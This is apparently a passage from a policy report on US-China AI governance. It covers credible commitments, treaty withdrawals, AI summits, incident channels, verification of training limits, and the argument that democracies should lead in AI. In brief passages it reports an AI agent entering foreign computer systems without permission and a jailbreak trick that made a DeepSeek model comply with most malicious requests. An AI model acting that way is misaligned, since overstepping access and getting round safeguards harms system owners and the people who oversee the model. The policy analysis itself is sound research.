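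The objection is strong against private rules on contested policy, such as which wars an army may fight. It is much weaker against a duty to follow the criminal law, because legislators wrote that law and courts interpret it. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore argue that the law is a more legitimate source of limits than a company's moral principles. Refusal also gives a company less power than it may seem to, because if its model refuses to arrest opposition politicians, the company still cannot make the government arrest anyone else.

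A company would still have some discretion over how its model applied the law, and could misuse that discretion. Congress could reduce it by writing the main prohibitions into a statute, requiring outside audits and giving agencies a quick way to challenge a model's mistaken refusal before a judge. Agencies could also buy from several developers, so that one company's error or private agenda would not disable a whole service.

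## Whether other countries can rely on a promise about AI

A government may refuse to limit its own AI if it expects a rival to keep going. An agreement between rivals removes that fear only if each believes the other will keep its word, and no outside authority can force the United States or China to do so. Each side therefore needs a credible commitment from the other, which is a promise others can rely on because breaking it would be damaging or difficult for the government that made it. Without one, each side needs verification, a way to check that the other is complying.

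### How reliable a partner has to be

A small calculation shows how promises and verification can substitute for each other. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose mutual restraint is worth B to a state, being betrayed costs it L, and continued racing is worth 0. If p is the chance that the other side complies, joining has an expected value of p × B − (1 − p) × L. That is positive, so the state should join, only if

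p > L ÷ (B + L)

With B = 1 and L = 3, the other side's chance of complying must exceed 0.75. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough to avert 80% of the loss, L falls to 0.6 and the chance must exceed only 0.375.

A partner that holds real elections may change government twice during the agreement. If the promise has a 0.8 chance of surviving each change, it has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of surviving both. At those odds, joining is worthwhile only with verification, since its expected value is −0.44 without verification and about 0.42 with it. Much weaker inspections would also be enough if they averted at least about 41% of the loss from a broken promise.

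The threshold also depends on the assumption that racing is worth 0. If racing instead has an expected value of −R, perhaps because hurried developers cause accidents, the threshold becomes (L − R) ÷ (B + L). With R = 1 it is 0.5, so a partner with a 0.64 chance of complying is good enough even without inspectors. A disagreement about whether to trust Beijing or Washington may therefore come from different estimates of how dangerous the race is.

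### Audience costs

The best-known reason to expect a high p from democracies comes from the political scientist James Fearon. His *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a public confrontation between two governments, in which either can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A bluffing leader would make the same threats as a serious one, so the other side learns little from words alone. But a leader who backs down suffers political damage at home, called an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation goes on. Leaders who are unwilling to fight therefore have reason to back down early, and one who doesn't is more likely to be willing to fight. Fearon expected democracies to have stronger domestic audiences, which would make their threats easier to believe.

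Later scholars extended the argument from threats to promises. As Bearce and Cook (2015) summarise it, citizens can see when their government breaks an international commitment and will punish the government for it. Charles Lipson argues in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that foreigners can follow a democracy's open debates and that its constitutional procedures make promises slow to undo. Lisa Martin argues in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that a legislature that helps make an agreement is more likely to pass the laws needed to carry it out.

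Experiments can test whether voters punish leaders who break their word. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) told American adults about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some were told that the president had stayed out from the start, and others that he had threatened to push the invader back and then done nothing. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher in the second group, though the invasion went ahead in both scenarios. The effect was strongest among politically active people, whose disapproval a president has most reason to fear.

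Tomz also found that the costs of backing down increased with escalation. However, Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz found higher costs when a country backed down after fighting had begun, but no evidence that a president could raise them beforehand by displaying force. This leaves a gap in the evidence for Fearon's model, in which leaders send signals by choosing how much to stake before any war.

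A promise to hold back on AI is closer to a promise to stay out of a conflict than to a threat to attack. Jack Levy and colleagues (2015) compared reactions to breaking each kind of commitment in a survey experiment, reported in *Backing Out or Backing In? Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*. Presidents lost support both when they threatened to intervene and then stayed out, and when they promised to stay out and then intervened. Those who broke a promise to stay out lost less, partly because the public was readier to accept new information as an excuse. A president who left an AI agreement could almost always cite new information, such as a report that China was about to overtake the United States.

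Participants in experiments are also told plainly that the leader broke his word, while voters in real politics may not be. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard's *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats that left them no way out. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched earlier statements, and they cared about national honour whether or not the president had made an explicit threat. Authoritarian opponents did not interpret democratic politics as the theory expects. The cases cannot show how much leaders feared a punishment they took care to avoid, but they suggest that this fear rarely decides a crisis.

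Autocrats, like democratic leaders, can face punishment at home for backing down from a threat. Jessica Weeks, in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), studied military disputes and measured how often threatened states responded with force, assuming that credible threats meet less resistance. Threats by democracies met no less resistance than threats by most autocracies. The exceptions were mainly personal dictatorships, where nobody can safely punish the ruler. In many one-party and military regimes, senior figures can coordinate to remove a leader, and foreigners can see this risk. China is still a one-party state, but Xi Jinping ended the presidential term limit in 2018 and has purged many senior officers, so his promises may now be less credible than his predecessors' were.

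Audience costs are probably small for AI. Very few Americans decide their vote on it, and they cannot punish a training run they don't know about. Even breaking a prominent promise can do a leader little political harm. A CNN poll in May 2018 found that 63% of Americans wanted to stay in the nuclear agreement with Iran. Donald Trump withdrew the United States that week, and his approval rating barely moved.

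### Whether democracies keep their agreements

Military alliances offer a more direct test, because a war shows which allies keep their promises. For *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell read the terms of alliance treaties to see what each ally had promised to do and in which wars. They found that states honoured their obligations about three-quarters of the time between 1816 and 1944. Earlier researchers had found a much lower rate, partly because they counted it as a broken promise when an ally stayed out of a war that its treaty did not cover.

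In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that democracies were less likely than other states to break an alliance. Great powers and states whose political institutions had changed since they signed were more likely to break one. These last two findings are relevant to the United States, a great power whose checks on the executive have weakened.

Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion about democracies in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). They argue that elections can bring to power a coalition that never wanted the promise its predecessor made, and that the voters who would bear the burden of keeping the promise may not be the ones who gained from making it. In their data, democracies were less likely than non-democracies to fight for their allies.

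Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel examined this mechanism in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009). They recorded whether each new leader depended on the same groups in society as the last one. A change of supporters made a state more likely to break an alliance, but the effect was much smaller in democracies. This suggests that elections alone do not make a democracy's promises unreliable, which is encouraging for its partners. It also suggests that something holds policy steady between elections, and the American institutions that operate between elections are the ones that have weakened most.

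Beth Simmons's *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) examines democracy and the rule of law separately in countries that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for imports. Countries with a strong rule of law were far more likely to comply, while more democratic ones were, if anything, slightly less likely to. If the pattern holds for AI, whether the US president obeys the law would tell a partner more than whether the country holds fair elections. But promises about AI would be harder to check, because monetary rules are public and banks quickly notice when a government breaks them.

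South Korea's experience supports Gartzke and Gleditsch. In December 2015, its government agreed with Japan to resolve "finally and irreversibly" the dispute over women whom the Japanese army had forced into brothels. It did not ask the National Assembly to approve the deal, which many Koreans disliked. After the Assembly impeached President Park Geun-hye, her elected successor called the deal flawed and closed the Japan-funded foundation. The promise failed even though South Korea's democracy was working well, because one president had made it without the support it needed to outlast her.

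### The legal form of an American promise

An American president can make a promise about AI in several legal forms, which differ in how many people must approve the promise and how many must agree to end it.

| Form | Who must agree | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president alone |
| Agreement with a statute behind it | The president and both chambers of Congress | The president may be able to leave the agreement, but only Congress can repeal the statute |
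| Executive agreement | The president | Any president |
| Informal statement | The president or an official | Any president, without notice |

A treaty would show broad support. With 56 seats, Senate Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans to approve one, so neither party could later call it the other's project. But a treaty is easier to leave than to join. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without ruling on whether he had the power to end it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the court held that many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out.

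Britain's Supreme Court went further in 2017, ruling that ministers could not start the process of leaving the European Union without an act of Parliament, because leaving would remove rights that Parliament had put into law. Congress tried something similar for NATO with a law of December 2023, which bars the president from leaving the alliance without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested the law, and the Justice Department argued in 2020 that Congress cannot restrict the president's power to withdraw from treaties.

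A treaty limiting AI training would be firmer if Congress also wrote the limits into domestic law, because they would still bind American developers after a president left the treaty. But a president can decline to enforce a statute. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump, who wanted time to arrange a sale, told the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending the delay for about a year. A foreign government that relied on an American AI statute would therefore also be relying on the president's willingness to enforce it.

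### The record of withdrawals

Presidents were leaving international agreements long before V-Dem recorded the sharp fall in American democracy.

| Year it took effect | President | Agreement | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Carter | Defence treaty with Taiwan | Recognition of the government in Beijing |
| 2002 | George W. Bush | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | New missile threats from other states |
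| 2018 | Trump | Iran nuclear agreement | Its limits expired and did not cover missiles |
| 2019 | Trump | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Russian violations |
| 2020 | Trump | Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights | Russian restrictions on flights |
| 2026 | Trump | World Health Organization membership | Its handling of COVID-19, and unfair dues |

Some of these reasons were good. NATO's other members agreed that Russia had violated the INF Treaty, and a country needs to be able to leave an agreement when the other side cheats. Carter and Bush gave the notice that their treaties required. The exit from the Iran agreement did more to harm American credibility, because international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Their inspections could not stop an American president who disliked the terms from withdrawing.

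President Obama made the agreement with Iran as an informal political commitment, partly because he could not have got 67 senators to support a treaty. The United States has also left, rejoined and again left both the Paris climate agreement and the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, as the presidency changed hands. Foreign governments therefore had reason well before 2025 to estimate that p was low, at least for promises that rest on one president.

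The pace has since increased, and in January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and agreements at once. His administration argues that many such bodies waste money or work against American interests, and that the country should not fund them. Voters who elected a critic of international organisations can reasonably expect him to act on his views. Democracy allows a country to change course in this way, but that also makes its partners hesitate to rely on its promises.

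Weaker checks also make it easier for a president to ignore the agreed procedure for changing or ending a commitment. A 2019 law required 120 days' notice to Congress before the United States announced that it was leaving the Open Skies Treaty, but the administration did not give it. In 2025 Trump cited drug smuggling and migration as an emergency and put tariffs on many goods from Canada and Mexico, despite a trade agreement that he had negotiated and Congress had approved. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law he used did not authorise tariffs. The courts thus enforced a limit, but by then two close partners that had relied on the agreement had faced the tariffs for about a year.

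### Backsliding governments in international organisations

Governments that weaken democracy at home are not the only ones that withdraw from international organisations. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945. States tended to leave when their interests had diverged from those of other members, when they had lost power, or when other important members had already left. Nationalism did not explain the pattern. These findings count against a simple prediction that democratic decline leads to withdrawal, though the data end before most of the American exits.

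Weaker checks probably did matter in Turkey. Its parliament approved the Istanbul Convention on violence against women in 2011 with no votes against. In 2021 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan withdrew Turkey from it by decree, and his office said others had used the convention to normalise homosexuality. By then he had gained much wider powers over parliament and the courts.

More often, backsliding governments stay in organisations and try to weaken scrutiny from within. Hungary and Poland each promised to veto any attempt to suspend the other's voting rights, the EU's strongest sanction. *Trojan Horses in Liberal International Organizations?* (Meyerrose and Nooruddin, 2023) found that backsliding members of the UN Human Rights Council tended to oppose resolutions aimed at particular countries. These governments had a clear motive, since later resolutions might target them. An AI body that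 inspected its members could meet the same resistance, while one that only shared research probably would not.

A political scientist writing in E-International Relations (2025) predicts that American democracy will collapse, leaving the world's three dominant military powers non-democratic and severely weakening the rules-based international order. He calls this careful speculation, and it goes well beyond the studies' evidence on backsliding, which comes mostly from small and medium-sized states that could not replace the organisations they joined. The United States could do more damage to an agreement by leaving than these states could, but it also has more reason to stay in one that restrains China.

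### AI summits

The international summits on AI have so far produced only non-binding joint statements. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. The British government complained that the text gave too little practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union did sign a binding treaty in September 2024, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, but it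 deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not require its members to apply it to national security.

Britain and the United States differ in the strength of their checks on the executive, but they made the same choice about signing. A country's level of democracy doesn't explain well whether it signs such texts. A country also gives up little by signing, which probably explains China's willingness to sign better than enthusiasm for restraint does.

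At least 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a broader declaration at the New Delhi summit of February 2026. It was again voluntary and dealt mostly with access to AI and its economic benefits. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. That position had not changed nine months later, when Trump told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He added that AI had some bad elements that governments had to manage carefully.

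### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Under Trump, the two countries returned to AI as part of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described a "first dialogue" on AI during the September 2026 talks.

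Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House did announce a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is due to meet again by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China published nearly the same text but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as ChinaTechNews shows in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two versions agree on substance, but neither defines what counts as an incident.

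Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describe what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests one trigger could be an AI agent entering computer systems in the other country without permission, much as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Each government would also need technical staff for the work and a domestic rule requiring companies to report serious incidents to it.

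The United States has no such federal rule, so the US government could first learn from the Chinese government that an American company's AI agent had broken into a Chinese system. China, though an autocracy, is better prepared on this narrow point because it has reporting rules for cybersecurity incidents.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. The dialogue's aims, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, included sharing good practice in testing advanced models, preventing misunderstandings and keeping human judgement in control. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Published accounts describe an understanding between the two leaders but do not mention a separate session of the dialogue or a working incident channel.

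Bessent described the understanding in two different ways the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that the rule covers any "major military operation". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Washington has also not explained whether a commander must confirm each strike or only approve the whole operation.

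China's account is vaguer still. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. This makes the commitment very weak, because nobody could say with confidence that either side had broken it.

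A promise about AI between the United States and China also depends on Trump and Xi staying in power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." A promise that lasts only while both are in charge expires by January 2029 at the latest, when Trump's term ends. That may be long enough for an incident channel, which each side can test within months, but it is too short for an agreement under which China gives up computing capacity that would take years to rebuild.

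Personal diplomacy has advantages over formal treaties. It is quick, and Trump's party will not attack a deal with China that it might have called weakness under a Democrat. The Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo, quoted in Global Times, concluded that the Republican losses in the midterms had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. The two armed forces are also talking more. They met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai two weeks later to discuss unsafe encounters. But a memorandum on preventing accidents has made slow progress because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

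A channel can also fail when it is needed. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Informal promises about computers also have a discouraging precedent. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions in the following months, but the decline had begun before the deal, so outsiders could not tell how much the promise had changed. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

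Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, told a panel that the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as relations now allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The administration considers its lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The restrictions give Beijing a reason to doubt that Washington wants mutual restraint, although they do not break any promise about AI safety.

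### What verification achieved between enemies

The United States and the Soviet Union made agreements work with very little trust. Under the arms treaties of 1972, each side used satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines, and promised not to hide them or interfere with the satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty. Moscow claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it. The violation did little harm because satellites exposed it before the radar was working.

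Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each country inspected the other's compliance, and some inspectors spent years outside a missile factory in the other country. Soviet voters could not punish their leaders for cheating, and no independent Soviet court would have stopped it, but the agreement worked because the United States could check Soviet compliance itself.

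The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then broke it by expanding the secret programme behind the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. In the same years, it largely kept the promises that the United States could check. The comparison is imperfect, since germ weapons are easier to hide than missiles and negotiators might have failed to agree on useful inspections.

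An agreement on AI would fall between these cases. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a city, and only a handful of companies make the chips, so satellites and sales records can reveal a good deal. They cannot show what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a medical model or a system for cyberattacks. A finished model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, and better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. A state can also rent computing power abroad, which inspectors would miss if they visited only its own data centres.

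*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check how AI models are trained. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors could examine a sample of chips, ask the developer to show which run had produced each fingerprint, and repeat parts of that run to test the answer. They would also have to track chip sales so that a state could not train a forbidden model on undeclared hardware. Nobody has yet shown that this works between hostile governments, each of which would distrust the other's chips and software.

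The human-control rule that Bessent described would be even harder to verify. A drone that waits for a soldier to press a button looks the same from outside as one that does not, and a software update can turn the first into the second. The two sides could exchange information about their procedures and commanders' training, but neither is likely to let the other read its weapons' code.

People can reveal some of what satellites and chips cannot. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues list six largely independent verification methods. Three rely on security features in chips or on devices attached to them, many of which engineers have yet to build or properly test. The other three rely on people, for example through whistle-blower programmes.

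These human methods work better in an open country. An American engineer who knew of a secret training run could tell a senator or a reporter, and Beijing could learn of it from the news. A Chinese engineer has no comparable choice, so Washington would need more intrusive inspections to be equally sure that China was keeping its promise. American openness makes an American promise easier to believe without any effort by China, even if nobody in Beijing trusts the president. That advantage shrinks when reporters lose sources or congressional committees stop asking questions.

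## The argument that democracies should lead in AI

The difference between an open country and a closed one matters for more than checking promises. Many people in American AI policy conclude from it that the United States and its democratic allies must build the most capable AI first and stay ahead of China. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI will give the country that leads in it decisive economic and military power.
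2. Democracies use such power with more restraint than autocracies do.
3. A comfortable lead gives developers time to make their systems safe.
4. Democracies should therefore get ahead and stay ahead.

Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because the effort to stay ahead might do more harm than a Chinese lead would. The argument therefore also depends on the assumption that racing would do less harm, which its supporters do not always defend.

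### How supporters make the case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he feared that if China built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first, it could impose a stable totalitarian regime on the world. One of his headings is "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety", as listed on a reading list at Aalborg University. In an interview that Dubach quotes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he said the stakes included "whether liberal democracy survives".

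Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente" of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The democracies would secure the supply of chips, build quickly and keep chips from their adversaries. They would deter opponents with military superiority and attract everyone else with a share of AI's benefits. In a newspaper article with the former White House official Matt Pottinger, Amodei (2025) urged the incoming Trump administration to establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world".

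Amodei's 2026 essays put more weight on safety. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a "buffer" they could use to build AI more carefully. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets a lead of 12 to 24 months as the goal. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that in September Amodei called for slower progress but still wanted the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible".

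The US government usually argues for American leadership in AI without mentioning democracy. In July 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, justified the AI Action Plan by saying the United States had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Common Dreams. In September 2026, Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins." A Chinese official could make the same arguments for China. An exception was Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris in February 2025 that countries using technology from autocracies could chain themselves to an "authoritarian master".

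### Whether a lead brings decisive power

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He imagines a data centre with the ability of 100 million geniuses, 10 million of whom could work on military strategy and another 10 million on making drones.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Wars also depend on factories, energy, minerals and allies. History gives him some support, since the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

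The size of the lead therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic cites estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of China's. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI considers the possibility that rewards grow faster than the lead. For example, an AI 5% better than its rival might bring an extra 5% of world output, while one 10% better might bring an extra 20%. If models also speed up research on their successors, a lead of months could grow to years. But Chinese developers can narrow the gap by training on the output of American models, a practice called distillation.

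A lead of several years could plausibly give a country decisive power, but it is doubtful that a lead of a few months would. Hacking is a partial exception, because the first country with a model that finds unknown software flaws can use them before anyone fixes them. Bauschard also warns that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh armies and factories, the United States may not be able to control it either.

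### Which part of democracy produces restraint

Current Affairs criticises Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and cites American aggression abroad. The objection has merit, because a government that treats its own citizens well may still attack other countries.

Established democracies almost never fight each other, but they do fight other states, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026. Jessica Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) found that autocracies in which civilian elites could punish the leader started military disputes about as rarely as democracies did, while personal dictatorships and military regimes started more. This suggests that restraint abroad depends on whether anyone can remove or overrule the leader, and elections are only one way to do that. Xi Jinping's purges have probably weakened this check on the leader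 in China, and a passive Congress weakens it in the United States.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2005), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examined which parts of democracy went with less torture, political imprisonment and killing by governments within their own countries. Competition between several parties mattered most. But only the most democratic countries had clearly better records, which the researchers attributed to accountability. Countries that had become more democratic without reaching that level saw little improvement in their records.

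Restraining a government's use of AI probably requires both competitive elections and checks on the executive, since courts and legislatures can stop an abuse that voters have not heard about. A country that keeps its elections but loses some of its checks can still correct an abuse eventually, so permanent misuse is less likely there than in an autocracy. But it is much less certain to prevent abuse than a country with its checks intact, and there is only a weak case for trusting its government with powers that nobody inspects.

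In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks democracies with strong AI as the second most worrying group, after the Chinese Communist Party, and observes that safeguards are "already gradually eroding in some democracies". He would let democracies use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely and supports new laws against such abuses. His case for democracies leading in AI therefore depends on limits that Congress has not fully enacted.

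### A weakened democracy and a closed autocracy

Democratic decline in the United States does not make a Chinese lead preferable. V-Dem still rates the United States far above China, and Americans can still sue their government, read about its mistakes and vote it out. However, the decline reduces how much danger is worth accepting for an American lead.

Suppose that racing raises the chance that a democracy gets decisive AI before an autocracy by s. The democracy would abuse that power with probability d, and the autocracy with probability a. Racing also adds r to the chance of a catastrophic accident. If the accident and the abuse would be equally bad, racing is worthwhile only if

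r < s × (a − d)

With invented values of s = 0.3, a = 0.6 and d = 0.1, racing is justified if it adds no more than 15 percentage points of accident risk. If weaker checks raise d to 0.3, the limit falls to 9 points. The democracy is the better leader in both cases, but weaker checks give it less reason to take risks to lead. It has even less reason if an accident would be worse than abuse.

### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

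Some evidence suggests that it matters which country's companies lead. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has an interest in the comparison. The figures also describe companies' habits and do not show that the leading companies or their government would use a larger lead to be more careful.

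Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to make AI reliably follow human intentions. But no single company can use America's lead over China to slow down alone, because it would lose customers to American rivals long before a Chinese company overtook it.

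Amodei therefore wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He acknowledges that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. The Trump administration has shown little interest, and Vance called the companies' appeals for regulation a Trojan horse.

The claim that power grows with the lead also makes it harder to believe that the leading country would slow down. If each extra month ahead is worth more than the last, its government has a strong reason to keep extending the lead and gives up more by being cautious.

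*America First*, an online essay, suggests that American labs could slow down together and still keep their lead, because Chinese models may depend partly on what American companies make public. The essay calls this speculation and recommends measuring how much of each foreign release depends on American models.

### Recovery and private control

Supporters have a good reply to worries about American democracy: institutions can recover faster than a country can regain a lost lead in AI. Polish voters removed a backsliding government in 2023, and South Korea's democracy score recovered within a year of its martial-law crisis, but a country that fell behind in self-improving AI might never catch up.

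The weakness in this reply is that American institutions may not recover in time. Anthropic expects AI capable of transforming the economy and the military balance by 2028, and Trump's term lasts until January 2029. If Anthropic is right, the state of American institutions over the next two years matters most, and whoever controls decisive AI during that time could prevent them from recovering. If progress is slower, American institutions have more time to recover, but losing the lead would also be easier to reverse.

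Another reply is that companies hold the lead in AI, so a president does not automatically control it. This offers some protection, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed its limits. Private control also gives great power to people nobody elected. Amodei himself lists AI companies among the possible abusers of AI and wants checks on both companies and governments.

### What racing does to oversight and cooperation

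*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that treating AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. The Cold War "missile gap" is a warning. In the late 1950s, American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, which helped justify a large American build-up. Satellites later showed that the Soviets had only a handful.

A race also gives a president a reason to avoid oversight, since he can describe any demand for tests or records as help for the enemy. When Trump was asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the country was ahead of China and should stay there. Anthropic agrees that governments in a close race may hesitate to regulate, and concludes that the lead should be larger. But Trump's administration has resisted binding rules while the United States is ahead, so there is little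 reason to think a bigger lead would make it accept them.

Some critics reject the race altogether. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that the strategy is against America's own security interests. He thinks nobody knows how to control AGI, so the first country to build it could lose along with everyone else. *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review warns that seeing the race as winner-takes-all raises the risk of conflict between the United States and China, possibly over Taiwan.

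Others want a deal between the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would take perhaps a decade to develop superintelligence instead of one year. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends building data centres in America and using the dialogue with China to prepare verification. A country can therefore try to stay ahead while it prepares for an agreement.

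Anthropic argues that talks with China will go best when the United States has a large advantage. The history of nuclear arms talks does not support this well. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Two cases prove little, but a weaker country has an obvious reason to refuse terms that would keep it behind.

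China's reaction to Amodei's September essay suggests the same difficulty. He called for global coordination, but he also wanted the United States to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the essay. The ministry has its own interest in getting the chips, but it is hard to persuade a rival to show restraint while promising to keep it behind.

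### What the argument has justified

| Policy | The case from national interest alone | What the democratic premise adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | They slow a military rival | A reason to share chips with democracies and refuse them to repressive states, even friendly ones |
| Faster permits for data centres | They bring investment and computing power | Very little |
| Resistance to AI regulation | Companies may move faster | A reason against it, since oversight helps make democracies safer leaders |

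Export controls are the policy most closely tied to the argument. When the Biden administration restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, it cited China's military and its human-rights abuses. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that of the factors America controls, access to chips and chip-making tools mattered most to whether China could catch up. Huawei is projected to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites. China has still narrowed the gap in models, according to NDTV. The controls may have slowed China without stopping it, but nobody can observe how far it would have got without them.

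In practice, US presidents' decisions about which countries can buy advanced chips have fit alliances, trade and investment better than form of government. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close partners nearly free access but limited access for Poland, Portugal and India. The Trump administration scrapped the rule and later approved advanced chips for companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies. Trump has also been willing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, though Beijing has avoided buying it in order to build up its own industry.

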